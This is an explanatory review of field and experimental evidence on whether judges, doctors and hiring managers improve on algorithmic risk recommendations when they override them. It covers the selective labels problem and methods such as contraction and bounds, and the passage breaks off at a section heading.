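# Do human overrides of algorithmic recommendations add information? The field evidence

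## What an override is and when it adds information

An override is a final human decision that differs from what an algorithm recommended for that case. Many courts, hospitals, child-protection agencies and employers now use software that estimates how likely some outcome is and recommends what to do. A judge, doctor, caseworker or manager still makes the final decision, partly to catch what the software misses. Researchers have long asked whether professionals do this or mostly replace good recommendations with worse ones. Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas by the 1950s, and economists and computer scientists have since studied the question in courts, clinics and workplaces.

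In one large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial received a short report from the pretrial services agency. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reproduces a redacted example. The algorithm rated this defendant 4 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest and 5 out of 6 for the risk of missing court, and it recommended release on condition that the defendant report to pretrial services in person. If the judge reads this report and orders detention anyway, she has overridden the algorithm. She may have spotted something that matters, such as a threat to a witness that never made it into the criminal record, or she may have been tired or disliked the defendant's manner, and the court file could look much the same in either case.

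### Scores, recommendations and what the judge knows

The two ratings are risk scores, the algorithm's estimates of how likely an outcome is. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest, prior convictions and pending charges, to a maximum of 73 for missing court and 30 for a new arrest, and the totals fall into six bands. People chose which combinations of bands lead to release, release with check-ins or detention, so a judge can disagree with a recommendation's prediction or with its view of how much risk is acceptable.

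Observable information means facts that both the algorithm and the judge can use, here mostly the criminal record and the current charges. Private information means facts the judge has and the algorithm does not. Some of it is in the same report, such as where the defendant lives, a fuller description of the charges, or a pretrial officer's note that the defendant may be a danger to the community. The judge learns more in the courtroom. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) mention expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as things a judge might take into account and a risk tool would not. Private information is not necessarily useful. The tattoo may well help to predict a rearrest, but it is harder to say whether remorse would.

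Noise is variation in human decisions that is unrelated to the outcome. Tiredness can cause it, and so can events outside the case. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that judges in Louisiana give longer juvenile sentences after the state university's football team loses unexpectedly. Bias is error in a consistent direction, as when a judge always treats a defendant's probation status as a sign of more danger than the records support. An analyst studying overrides can correct for a bias if its direction is known, but noise has no direction, so about all the analyst can do is average several people's judgments or ignore them.

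### Meehl's broken leg

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, made the classic argument for allowing overrides in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book that mostly argued against them. He reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' judgment with a statistical formula, and in every one the formula did as well or better. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues later pooled studies of human health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

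But Meehl allowed an exception. Suppose a formula gives a professor a high chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he broke his leg this morning. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare in the data behind it, so anyone who knows about the leg should overrule it.

Cases like this occur in hospitals. Emergency doctors often use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points from nine patient characteristics, to judge whether someone with bleeding in the gut needs to stay in hospital. Alur and colleagues note that the score doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The patient's electronic record may not list them either, but a doctor can ask the patient.

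A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override a formula, because nobody disputes the fact, it almost settles the outcome, and nothing in the formula already stands in for it. Reasons that come up in practice tend to be weaker. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a test of such reasons at Oregon, where the psychology department had introduced a cutoff on grades and test scores for applicants to its graduate program. Dawes told the admissions committee that they would see only applicants above the cutoff, then slipped in some from below it who had a particular strength that grades and scores did not reflect. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of the planted applicants highly enough for a chance of admission. For each one, an applicant above the cutoff had a comparable strength. This can't prove that the cutoff was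 a good one, because it measured the committee's ratings and not how the planted applicants would have done as students. But it does suggest that strengths that seem exceptional can be common among the other applicants.

A few experiments have tested overrides more directly by giving people a formula and letting them try to improve on it. In one that Dawes and colleagues describe, participants tried to pick the winners of baseball's Most Valuable Player award after learning that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always following that rule would have produced 14 correct answers. Participants averaged fewer, and those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. The knowledgeable participants may even have remembered some of the winners, which would have been very good private information.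 In an earlier experiment on psychiatric diagnosis, experts were given a simple scoring rule, and their judgments were still less valid than the rule's results. People who are free to override a formula seem to see too many exceptions to it.

It is less clear how far this applies to doctors or judges. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers had tried the method in only a few contexts. They also list exceptions, mainly in medicine, where the expert had more information than the formula did. In one, a critical-care doctor who had seen and examined the patients made better predictions than APACHE-II, a scoring system for the severity of illness. Its successor, APACHE-III, then outperformed doctors' judgment of this kind at predicting which intensive-care patients would survive to leave hospital. So an expert's advantage from private information may last only until somebody improves the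 formula.

### Disagreeing about the line and disagreeing about the order

Some overrides involve no disagreement about prediction. For example, a strict judge might accept the algorithm's ranking of defendants from safest to riskiest but release only the safest 60 of every 100, when the algorithm recommends releasing 80. She overrides 20 recommendations in every 100 without any view of her own about who is dangerous. Her misconduct rate (the share of released defendants who miss court or are rearrested before their case ends) will probably be lower than the rate under the recommendations, but moving the algorithm's cutoff would produce the same result.

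In a threshold disagreement, the judge ranks cases as the algorithm does but draws the line at a different level of risk. In a ranking disagreement, she orders the cases differently. She might think, for example, that a defendant the algorithm scores as a 5 is safer than one it scores as a 2. Only ranking disagreements test her skill at prediction. Where to draw the line depends on how much detention a given reduction in misconduct is worth, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly treat as a normative rather than an empirical question.

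A difference in where doctors and an algorithm set the cutoff for admission can look like a difference in how well they predict outcomes. Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They counted a doctor's decision as correct if the doctor admitted someone who went on to have a bad outcome or sent home someone who did not. By that measure, the doctors were right 55% of the time, while a rule that admitted everyone with a Glasgow-Blatchford score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. But that rule admits 40% of patients, and the doctors admitted 86%. The rule would also have sent home about a quarter of the patients who did badly, against roughly 1% for the doctors. With the cutoff lowered to admit everyone who scores above 0, the rule admits 88% of patients, about as many as the doctors did, and its accuracy drops to 53%. Nearly all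 of the gap came from the choice of cutoff, and most people would want an emergency room to choose a cautious one.

Angelova and colleagues build their method around this point. They take each judge's own release rate, move the algorithm's cutoff until the algorithm would release the same share of defendants, and subtract one misconduct rate from the other:

ΔM = (judge's misconduct rate) − (algorithm's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate)

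ΔM is zero for the strict judge above, negative for a judge who picks safer people than the algorithm would, and positive for one who picks riskier people. Treating ΔM as a measure of skill assumes that the judge's only aim is to prevent misconduct. The law in that city requires this, but professionals elsewhere often override recommendations to serve aims the score leaves out.

A negative ΔM also doesn't show where the judge's skill comes from. She may have useful private information, or she may weigh the recorded facts better than the algorithm does, which is quite possible because many bail tools are deliberately simple. In the second case, a better algorithm could match her and the override would be unnecessary.

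### A hundred defendants

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80. The algorithm would also release 80, but not quite the same 80. Here "offend" means missing court or getting rearrested.

| | Algorithm would release | Algorithm would detain |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge releases** | 70 people, of whom 7 offend | 10 people, of whom 2 offend |
| **Judge detains** | 10 people, of whom 4 would have offended | 10 people |

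Reading along the top row, 9 of the judge's 80 released defendants offend, or 11.25%. Reading down the left-hand column, 11 of the algorithm's 80 would have, or 13.75%. The release rates are equal, so the difference can't come from strictness. ΔM is −2.5 percentage points, and the judge's overrides add information. (Nobody in a real court ever observes the 4, because those ten people were in jail. For now, take the number as known.)

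The judge made twenty overrides. Eight of the ten people she released against the recommendation did not offend, and four of the ten she detained would have, so she was right twelve times and wrong eight. Although six of the people she detained would not have offended, her detentions look better when considered together with her releases. She jailed ten people with a 40% chance of offending and released ten with a 20% chance, which left the number of people in jail unchanged.

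If the 2 and the 4 are switched, 4 of the ten people the judge releases against the recommendation offend, and only 2 of the ten she detains against it would have. Her rate is now 11 of 80 and the algorithm's is 9 of 80. She is right in eight of her twenty overrides and wrong in twelve, but a count of overrides would not distinguish her from the judge in the first example.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

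Defenders of human oversight tend to conflate three claims, each of which can be true even if the next is false: that the human's decision contains information the algorithm lacks, that overrides improve accuracy on average, and, most ambitiously, that human and algorithm together outperform either alone.

The judge in the switched version shows how. Suppose that 7 of the ten people whom she and the algorithm would both detain would have offended. Among the eighty people the algorithm would release, 10% of those she also releases offend, and 20% of those she detains would have offended. Among the twenty the algorithm would detain, 40% of those she releases offend, and 70% of those she also detains would have offended. In both groups, the people she detains are riskier than the people she releases, so her decisions contain information that the recommendation lacks. Her overrides still do harm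 because she gives that information far too much weight, releasing people with a 40% risk while detaining people with a 20% risk.

Her opinion would be useful under a different rule. If the court had to release ninety people and the score could not tell the riskiest twenty apart, the ten she favors among them would include four who offend, compared with five or six among ten picked at random.

Alur and colleagues make the same point with a small model. Let the outcome be *Y* = *X* + *U* + noise, where the algorithm sees only *X* and the expert sees both *X* and *U*. The algorithm's best prediction is *X*. The expert registers only whether each quantity is positive or negative, so her prediction is sign(*X*) + sign(*U*) plus some noise of her own. Under some ordinary distributions of these quantities, the algorithm predicts much better than she does, even after an analyst rescales her predictions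 to fit the outcome as well as possible. Yet her prediction contains information about *U* that the algorithm's lacks, and comparing their accuracy would not reveal it.

The judge in the example could be using only recorded facts that a yes-or-no recommendation leaves out. The emergency-room data allow a test of whether doctors use more than the recorded inputs. Alur and colleagues paired patients whose nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score were identical, so no algorithm using only those inputs could have told them apart. In 44 of 1,000 such pairs, the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and exactly one of the two had a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44, the patient with the bad outcome was the one the doctors had admitted. A possible weakness is that "bad outcome" included urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, which is more likely for someone already in a hospital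 bed. However, a separate specialist usually decided on that treatment, and the researchers also counted readmissions. Even allowing for this weakness, 42 to 2 is hard to attribute to chance. These doctors therefore knew things that the score left out, although their decisions overall were about as accurate as the score's at a similar admission rate.

Information of this kind is most useful to an institution that knows which cases to use it in. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) looks for groups of cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart and checks whether human judgment can distinguish the cases within a group. It finds that algorithms often beat people on average, but that human judgment can still improve the prediction in particular cases, and that one can identify those cases in advance. That would favor allowing some overrides and refusing others.

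To know whether the human and algorithm together beat either alone, we also need to know how the human would have done without the algorithm. The example of the hundred defendants doesn't include that information. In the original version, the judge saw the algorithm's report and did better than the algorithm, but she might have done even better without the report.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when a human and an algorithm together are more accurate than either alone on yes-or-no questions. If the final decision follows the human's first judgment and the algorithm whenever the two agree, the combination beats both exactly when it meets two conditions. In the cases where the final decision sides with the human against the algorithm, the human must be right more often than wrong, which in Meehl's terms means finding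 more real broken legs than imaginary ones. The algorithm must also be right more often than wrong in the cases where the final decision sides with it against the human.

In seven clinical studies, doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. In three of the studies, the final decisions were more accurate than either the doctors or the AI alone. The doctors alone had been slightly more accurate than the AI in all three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and their overrides made the final decisions less accurate than the AI's. For instance, radiologists reading knee scans kept their own diagnosis over a simulated AI's 440 times and were right 202 times. They were 76% accurate alone and 77% accurate with the AI, which was 80% accurate by itself.

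These doctors seem to have corrected the AI too freely, much like the baseball experts. The radiologists wrongly deferred to it 21 times and wrongly rejected its advice 238 times, and the other three failures were similarly lopsided. These counts don't fit well with the explanation Campagner and colleagues give, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

The broader experimental record is similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. In the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, since most experimenters never measured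 the AI alone, and results varied widely between experiments. Many of the tasks were also unlike accepting or rejecting a recommendation. But an earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older and non-generative systems, also found a shortfall, of a little under a quarter of a standard deviation.

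## The selective labels problem and ways around it

In the example of the hundred defendants, four of the ten people the judge detained against the recommendation would have offended if released. A real analyst would know only that the ten were in jail.

The selective labels problem arises when outcomes exist only for cases that received one of the possible decisions, and the decision-maker chose which cases those were. "Label" is the machine-learning term for the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Released defendants are therefore not a random sample of all defendants, as Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Economists had worked on similar gaps for decades, such as the one in wage data, which exist only for people who have jobs.

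### What goes unrecorded

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, write the problem in one line. Let *D* be 1 if the judge releases a defendant and 0 if she detains him. Let *Y\** be 1 if he would offend when released and 0 if he would not. The court's records then contain

*Y* = *D* × *Y\**

For a released defendant, *Y* equals *Y\**. For a detained defendant, *Y* is 0 whatever *Y\** is, so a recorded 0 can belong to a harmless person who was released or a dangerous person who was detained. A detained defendant's *Y\** is a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened if the judge had released them.

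The same gap exists wherever a professional's decision determines whether anyone finds out what happens next.

| Setting | Decision that reveals the outcome | Override with a visible result | Override with a hidden result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Hire | Hiring an applicant the test rated poorly | Rejecting an applicant the test rated well |
| Bail | Release | Releasing a defendant the algorithm would detain | Detaining a defendant the algorithm would release |
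| Child protection | Screen in (send an investigator) | Investigating a family with a low risk score | Not investigating a family with a high risk score |
| Breast screening | Recall for further tests | Recalling a woman the AI cleared | Not recalling a woman the AI flagged |

An institution can check about half of its overrides directly, and which half depends on the setting. A court never finds out whether a judge was too strict with a particular defendant, while a child-protection agency may never find out that a caseworker was too lenient with a particular family.

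The gap is not always complete. If a radiologist wrongly decides against recall, the cancer may well turn up later, although by then nobody can be sure how much of it was visible on the original mammogram. Child-protection records are less forgiving. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, worked with 83,311 referrals to the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Each came with more than 800 variables about the children and adults involved. The outcome was whether the child went to live outside the home within 730 days, and the researchers had it only for calls that a worker had screened in. (An investigation can also change what happens to the child, which is a separate difficulty.)

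### The hundred defendants as a court would see them

The court's records would show that 9 of the 80 defendants the judge released went on to offend: 7 of the 70 the algorithm would also have released, and 2 of the 10 it would have detained.

The algorithm would have released the same seventy people plus the ten who are in jail. Its misconduct rate would be 7 of 80, or 8.75%, if none of those ten had offended, and 17 of 80, or 21.25%, if all ten had. The judge's own rate is 11.25%, so ΔM, her rate minus the algorithm's at the same release rate, could be anything from +2.5 to −10 percentage points. We therefore can't tell from the records whether her rate is higher or lower than the algorithm's.

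It helps to write the comparison as a swap. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, split it into a measured part and an unmeasured part. When the judge and the algorithm release equally many people, they differ only in that she releases ten people the algorithm would not and detains ten it would release. If *u* is the number of those detained people who would have offended, then

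ΔM = (2 − *u*) / 80

The records contain the 2 but not *u*. The judge beats the algorithm if *u* is more than 2, so the methods below are all ways to learn something about *u*.

### Borrowing outcomes from similar defendants

The simplest remedy is to estimate *u* from people with similar records who were released. Of the 70 defendants whom the judge and the algorithm would both release, 7 offended, or 10%. If the 10 in jail would have offended at the same rate, *u* is 1 and the algorithm's misconduct rate is 8 of 80, or 10%. That estimate makes the judge look 1.25 points worse than the algorithm, when she was actually 2.5 points better because *u* was 4.

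Statisticians often reach the same estimate by weighting. The judge released 70 of the 80 people the algorithm would release, so each of the 70 counts as 80/70 of a person, and the 7 offenders among them count as 8.

Both versions assume that outcomes are missing at random given the records. Writing *X* for the recorded facts, this says

P(*Y\** = 1 | *X*, detained) = P(*Y\** = 1 | *X*, released)

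In words, people with the same records would have offended equally often whichever way the judge decided. That is reasonable if her choices between similar people are mostly noise, but false if she has useful private information, because she then tends to detain the riskier of two people who look alike on paper. A study of overrides that makes this assumption therefore rules out such information from the start. The judge could still outperform the algorithm by weighing the recorded facts better, but anything else she knows would count against her, because the more she knows, the more the borrowed rate understates the risk of the people she detained and the better the algorithm looks.

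The assumption can also fail when no comparable defendants were released. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder or for violating a domestic-violence protective order may be ineligible for release. If no judge ever releases such people, weighting cannot supply their outcomes. A model trained on released defendants will still produce a score for them, but only by extrapolating from people accused of other things. This violates the condition statisticians call positivity, which requires every kind of case to have a real chance of getting the decision that reveals the outcome.

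De-Arteaga and colleagues altered the Allegheny data to see how much damage this could do. They kept the real decisions and outcomes for calls that workers were almost certain to investigate, and treated all the other calls as screened out and harmless. A model trained only on the investigated calls did not learn that the others were harmless. Its performance looked fine on calls with recorded outcomes, and the problem appeared only when the researchers included the screened-out calls in the test. The problem was much smaller in the unaltered data, apparently because workers were rarely confident about screening a call out.

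In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) trusted the workers where the workers agreed. If a call had less than a 5% chance of investigation, they recorded it as harmless and trained the model on that label. This may be a good way to build a model, but it is circular as a way to judge overrides, because it counts the experts as correct in the cases where nobody can check them. As the researchers acknowledge, experts can agree because they share a mistake or a bias, and the recorded outcomes alone can't show whether they do.

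Asking outside experts is a little better, because they have no decision of their own to defend. The problem is severe after a cardiac arrest, when doctors' treatment decisions determine which patients have a recorded recovery outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) adds experts' judgments of what would have happened to patients without a recorded outcome. But these experts probably learned the same medicine as the treating doctors, so if the profession is too pessimistic about some kind of patient, their annotations may be too.

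### Admitting what the data cannot say

Another response is to leave the unknown outcomes blank and report the whole range, here 7 to 17 offenders among the algorithm's 80. These best-case and worst-case bounds need no assumption about the judge, but they are very wide. Suppose none of the ten people she released against the recommendation had offended. Her rate would be 7 of 80, the same as the algorithm's best case, so an analyst could conclude only that she did no worse. If all ten had offended, her rate would be 17 of 80, which is the algorithm's worst case. When release rates are equal, an analyst can never use these bounds to prove that either the judge or the algorithm is strictly better, even with more cases.

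Some comparisons hold even under worst-case assumptions about the missing outcomes. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* whether an institution could replace its current algorithm with one that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair. They measure accuracy by the share of cases the algorithm misclassifies, and fairness by how similar the two groups are in the share of people who receive a given decision. The missing outcomes affect only the accuracy measure, because an analyst can count decisions without knowing what happened afterwards.

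Liu and colleagues fill in each missing outcome with whatever the current algorithm predicted, so that it makes no errors on those cases. If a rival algorithm is still more accurate for both groups, it would be more accurate however the gaps were filled. They prove that when the current algorithm fails this test, one particular rival outperforms it whatever the missing outcomes were, and they show how to construct that rival. The method requires some recorded outcomes of both types (offended and did not offend, say) for essentially every kind of case, so it would still not work for the New Hampshire murder defendants. If outcomes are missing at random, the data identify the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness exactly, not just a range. The paper is theoretical, with applications to real data still to come.

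This works for two algorithms because they can disagree about people whose outcomes are on record. Comparing a judge with an algorithm is harder because her own decisions determine which outcomes are missing. Whenever she rejects a recommendation to release someone, there is no record of what that person would have done if released. Assuming the algorithm was right in all these cases always makes it appear at least as good as the judge.

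### Limiting how much the judge could know

Between assuming that private information doesn't matter and allowing it to matter without limit, there is a lot of room. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy turn that room into a dial. For people with the same records *x*, they define

δ(*x*) = P(*Y\** = 1 | detained, *x*) − P(*Y\** = 1 | released, *x*)

This is the extra risk of detained people that the records do not explain. The misconduct rate if everyone with those records went free is then

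rate among the released + (share detained) × δ(*x*)

The judge detained one in eight of the eighty people the algorithm would release, and the misconduct rate among those she released is 10%. The true δ is 30 percentage points (40% minus 10%), so the algorithm's actual misconduct rate is 10% + (1/8 × 30%) = 13.75%. Setting δ to zero gives the missing-at-random answer, and letting it take any possible value gives the best and worst cases. The analyst picks limits on δ between these two extremes.

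An analyst can set the bounds as multiples. For example, she might assume that detained people are at least as risky as released people with the same records and at most five times as risky. Then between 1 and 5 of the ten would have offended, the algorithm's misconduct rate lies between 8 and 12 of 80, and the judge's 9 of 80 could be better or worse. The judge does better than the algorithm if the people she detained were more than twice as risky as the similar people she released. A reader who knows something about the court can assess whether that is plausible more easily than they can estimate ΔM directly.

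Rambachan and colleagues applied this approach to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. Whether an applicant would default is unknown if the bank rejects the application or the applicant turns down the loan. An analyst who ignored unrecorded factors would conclude that the bank's benchmark credit score was more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. The researchers report how strong unrecorded factors would have to be for that difference to disappear, which they call the breakdown level. They also found that changing the assumed limits on these factors substantially changed which applicants counted as high-risk.

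The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to choose the limits and can't use the records to check them. In the example, detained people were four times as risky, so even a seemingly generous limit of three times would exclude the truth. A proxy outcome can help, such as whether a rejected mortgage applicant later defaulted on a credit card. Using one requires assuming that it tracks the real outcome as closely for rejected people as for accepted ones.

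### Contraction: using judges who release more people

Judges in the same courthouse release defendants at different rates, so some people a strict judge would detain go free because a more lenient judge heard their case. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this variation to develop a method called contraction.

The method needs quasi-random assignment, meaning that cases are assigned to judges nearly at random, so that each judge gets a comparable mix. It also needs judges to differ in leniency. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each judge assigns a harm *a* to an offence and a harm *b* to a detention, and releases anyone whose risk she believes is below *b*/*a*. A judge who thinks an offence is four times as bad as a detention releases people up to a risk of 25%, and one who thinks it is only twice as bad releases people up to 50%.

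Suppose a more lenient judge in the same courthouse also sees 100 defendants, with the same mix of risk, and releases 90.

| | Algorithm would release | Algorithm would detain |
|---|---|---|
| **Lenient judge releases** | 78 people, of whom 10 offend | 12 people, of whom 5 offend |
| **Lenient judge detains** | 2 people | 8 people |

Contraction then goes as follows.

1. Take the 90 people the lenient judge released. Their outcomes are all on record, and 15 of them offended.
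2. Rank the 90 by the algorithm's risk score.
3. Starting with the riskiest, move people to an imaginary jail until the number still free matches the strict judge's 80. This removes ten people, all of them from the twelve in the right-hand column. Suppose that 5 of the ten had offended.
4. Count the offenders among the 80 who remain. There are 10, or 12.5%.

The strict judge's rate was 9 of 80, or 11.25%, so the 80 people she released were a safer group than the 80 the algorithm chose from the lenient judge's releases. The comparison didn't require guessing what anyone in jail would have done.

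On its own, the algorithm would have released 80 people, of whom 11 would have offended, a rate of 13.75% rather than 12.5%. The rates differ because contraction can only remove people from the lenient judge's release list. The two people she detained against the recommendation therefore stay in jail, and one of them would have offended. Two people from the right-hand column take their places, and neither offended. Contraction thus measures the combined result of the lenient judge deciding first and the algorithm then detaining some of the people she released. If she has useful private information, some of its benefit is attributed to the algorithm.

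Kleinberg and colleagues therefore add an assumption about skill. They assume that, among people with the same records and at the same release rate, the people released by different judges have the same average unrecorded risk. If lenient judges are better than strict ones at assessing that risk, the contracted list will look good partly for that reason.

The same table can also give bounds without any assumption about skill. Of the 80 people the algorithm would release, the lenient judge released 78, and 10 offended. The other two outcomes are unknown, so between 10 and 12 of the 80 would offend. Because cases were assigned almost by lottery, the strict judge's defendants should be much the same, which puts the algorithm's misconduct rate between 12.5% and 15%, above the strict judge's 11.25%. Rambachan and colleagues derive bounds of this type for any number of judges, using the highest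 lower limit and the lowest upper limit from the judges' records. They also point out that contraction gives a single point within the range the data allow. In this example that point is 12.5%, the end of the range most favorable to the algorithm.

The example makes the problem easier than it is in real courts. It ignores chance differences between the two caseloads and has a lenient judge who released nearly everyone the algorithm considered safe. When the most lenient judge detains many of those people, the bounds widen again. Contraction also cannot evaluate release rates higher than hers. It becomes unreliable if she heard few cases or seldom agreed with the algorithm, because then few people remain on the list. Angelova and colleagues address the limit on leniency by extrapolating to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone, and other researchers model how judges make decisions. Both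 approaches need further assumptions.

### The New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues made the best-known use of contraction, with records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They chose failure to appear in court as the outcome because New York law at the time required judges to consider only the risk of flight. They predicted it from each defendant's record and current charges, using a model made of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. About 71% of the time, the model gave a released defendant who had missed court a higher risk score than one who had not.

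The judges seemed to miss some of the risk the model detected. They released almost half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. This result doesn't require contraction, because the outcomes of released defendants are on record. Taken alone, it can't show that the judges were wrong to release so many, since the defendants they detained may have been even riskier.

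For the contraction, the researchers sorted judges into five groups by leniency, comparing judges who worked in the same place at around the same time. They took the defendants released by the most lenient group and let the algorithm choose which of them to detain. Stricter judges had reduced missed court dates by detaining more people, and the algorithm could have achieved the same reduction with roughly half as many additional detentions.

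The reason appears to be that strict judges ranked defendants' risk differently from the model. Their additional detentions came from across the whole range of predicted risk. If they had agreed with the model about who was risky and only set a lower threshold for detention, those detentions would have come from the riskiest people whom the lenient judges released. Either the strict judges were acting on private information that often contradicted the records, or much of their additional strictness was noise. The contraction result favors noise, because valuable private information should have made the strict judges' choices better than the algorithm's, and they were worse.

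The study's most quoted numbers come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm ranked all defendants. If the city had released the same share as before, failures to appear would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have detained up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear.

The headline gains come from a different method than contraction. An algorithm that ranks everybody will release some people whom even the lenient judges detained, so the researchers filled in those people's outcomes using released defendants with similar records. The gains therefore depend on the missing-at-random assumption, and they are biased in the algorithm's favor if judges know something useful that the records omit. Kleinberg and colleagues recalculated the results under different assumptions about how much riskier the detained defendants were. The contraction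 result is still firmer. It supports the narrower claim that judges who want to detain more people than their lenient colleagues do could choose the additional detainees better.

That claim depends on the lenient judges being no more perceptive than the strict ones, and it covers only people whom some judge was willing to release. If judges are most skilled at assessing the most alarming defendants, whom all of them detain, contraction would not detect that skill.

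A more basic limitation for the question of overrides is that no judge in the data saw the algorithm's scores, because the researchers built it afterwards from old records. The study compares judges with an algorithm, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish from studying what happens when judges receive an algorithm's advice. An algorithm that beats judges in a simulation may not improve their decisions when they use it.

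The New York disagreements are therefore not overrides, and it's hard to say whether overrides would have been better or worse. Some of the judges' choices were probably oversights, such as a missed line in a long criminal record, and a judge who saw a high score might have looked again and changed her mind. The remaining disagreements would be ones she had thought about, and a larger share of them might reflect private information. But she might also have followed the score when she knew better, or rejected it when she was confident without good reason. Still, the study makes it harder to presume that judges' disagreements with an algorithm are usually well founded.

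### Collecting the missing outcomes

The surest way to learn what rejected people would have done is to accept some of them at random. Suppose judges in a large court detain 1,000 people a year against the algorithm's recommendation, and the court releases 100 of them by lottery. If 40 offend, the estimated rate is 40%, give or take about 10 points. In the running example the judge needed a rate above 20% to beat the algorithm, so this result would be enough to show that the overrides did so, without assuming anything about what judges know.

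It would also lead to 40 missed court dates or new arrests that detention would have prevented, while sparing 60 people a needless stay in jail. Few courts are likely to accept that for defendants whom a judge has just called dangerous. Courts might agree to a lottery that leaves out the most worrying cases, but then the results wouldn't cover those cases, where the judge's private information may be most useful.

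Audits are easier to arrange when the cautious decision is the one that reveals the outcome. A child-protection hotline could send investigators to a random sample of the calls its workers would screen out. This would take staff time and mean unwelcome visits for some families, but it might make a few children safer. Screening programs could have a second radiologist review images from a random sample of the women the first did not recall, although only further tests would show for certain who had cancer.

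Inconsistent human decisions can work somewhat like a lottery, even when nobody planned one. A recruiter who rejects an application on a busy Friday might have accepted it on Monday, so the applicants accepted on Monday show how the rejected ones might have done. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) works out what this means for algorithms trained on past résumé screening. The algorithm can learn to correct the screeners' biases if their decisions were noisy enough, but if they were consistent, it will reproduce those biases or make them worse, because the kinds of applicants they always rejected never appear in the data. Noise makes individual decisions worse but provides the evidence needed to judge them, so an employer whose managers all reject the same applicants will have very little of that evidence.

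## Managers who overrule hiring tests and stock orders

Employers rarely hire at random from the applicants they reject, but most know how long each hire stays. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) used job-tenure records from 15 companies to study overrides without needing to know how most of the rejected applicants would have done.

The companies were all filling the same low-skilled service job. The exact job is confidential, but it resembled data entry, call-center work or grading standardized tests. Each employee worked alone at essentially one task. Turnover was high. Among people whose jobs had ended, the median stay was 99 days, and about one in six employees left after only a month. The companies lost money on those who left that early, because new employees spent their first weeks in paid training.

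The companies bought an online test to reduce turnover. It took applicants 30 to 60 minutes and asked about their computer skills, personality, reasoning and how they would handle situations at work. An algorithm built on the records of earlier employees used the answers to rate 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow (moderate potential) and 20% red (the lowest rating). The companies' HR managers saw the color and were encouraged to use it, but they could still hire the person they preferred based on an interview or a résumé.

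The colors predicted how long employees would stay. Among employees who were hired after testing began and whose jobs had since ended, greens had stayed 122 days on average, yellows 110 and reds 92. Locations adopted the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare changes at locations that had just adopted it with changes over the same months at locations that had not. With all their controls, they found that testing lengthened stays by just over 25%. The gain was about 14% when they counted only jobs that had already ended.

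### Counting exceptions

Hoffman and colleagues call an override an exception. A manager makes one by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one in the same pool goes unhired, or a red applicant when a yellow or green one goes unhired. A pool is everyone a manager was considering for one location in one month.

Managers with many greens to choose from have more chances to make exceptions than managers with few, so a simple count would be misleading. The researchers instead count every pair in which a hired applicant had a worse color than an unhired one, and divide by the largest number of such pairs the manager could have produced:

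exception rate = [yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × (greens and yellows not hired)] / maximum possible

Suppose four greens, three yellows and three reds apply for two jobs. The manager would depart most from the test's ranking by hiring two reds. Each would be hired over seven higher-rated applicants, which makes 14 pairs.

| Manager hires | Pairs in the wrong order | Exception rate |
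|---|---|---|
| Two greens | 0 | 0% |
| One green, one yellow | 3 | 21% |
| One green, one red | 6 | 43% |
| Two yellows | 8 | 57% |
| Two reds | 14 | 100% |

The average rate in the real pools was 22%, close to the second row, although a real pool had about 260 applicants. Managers differed a good deal. The standard deviation between managers was about 10 percentage points, after averaging each manager's rate over all the pools she hired from.

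### What frequent exceptions should lead to

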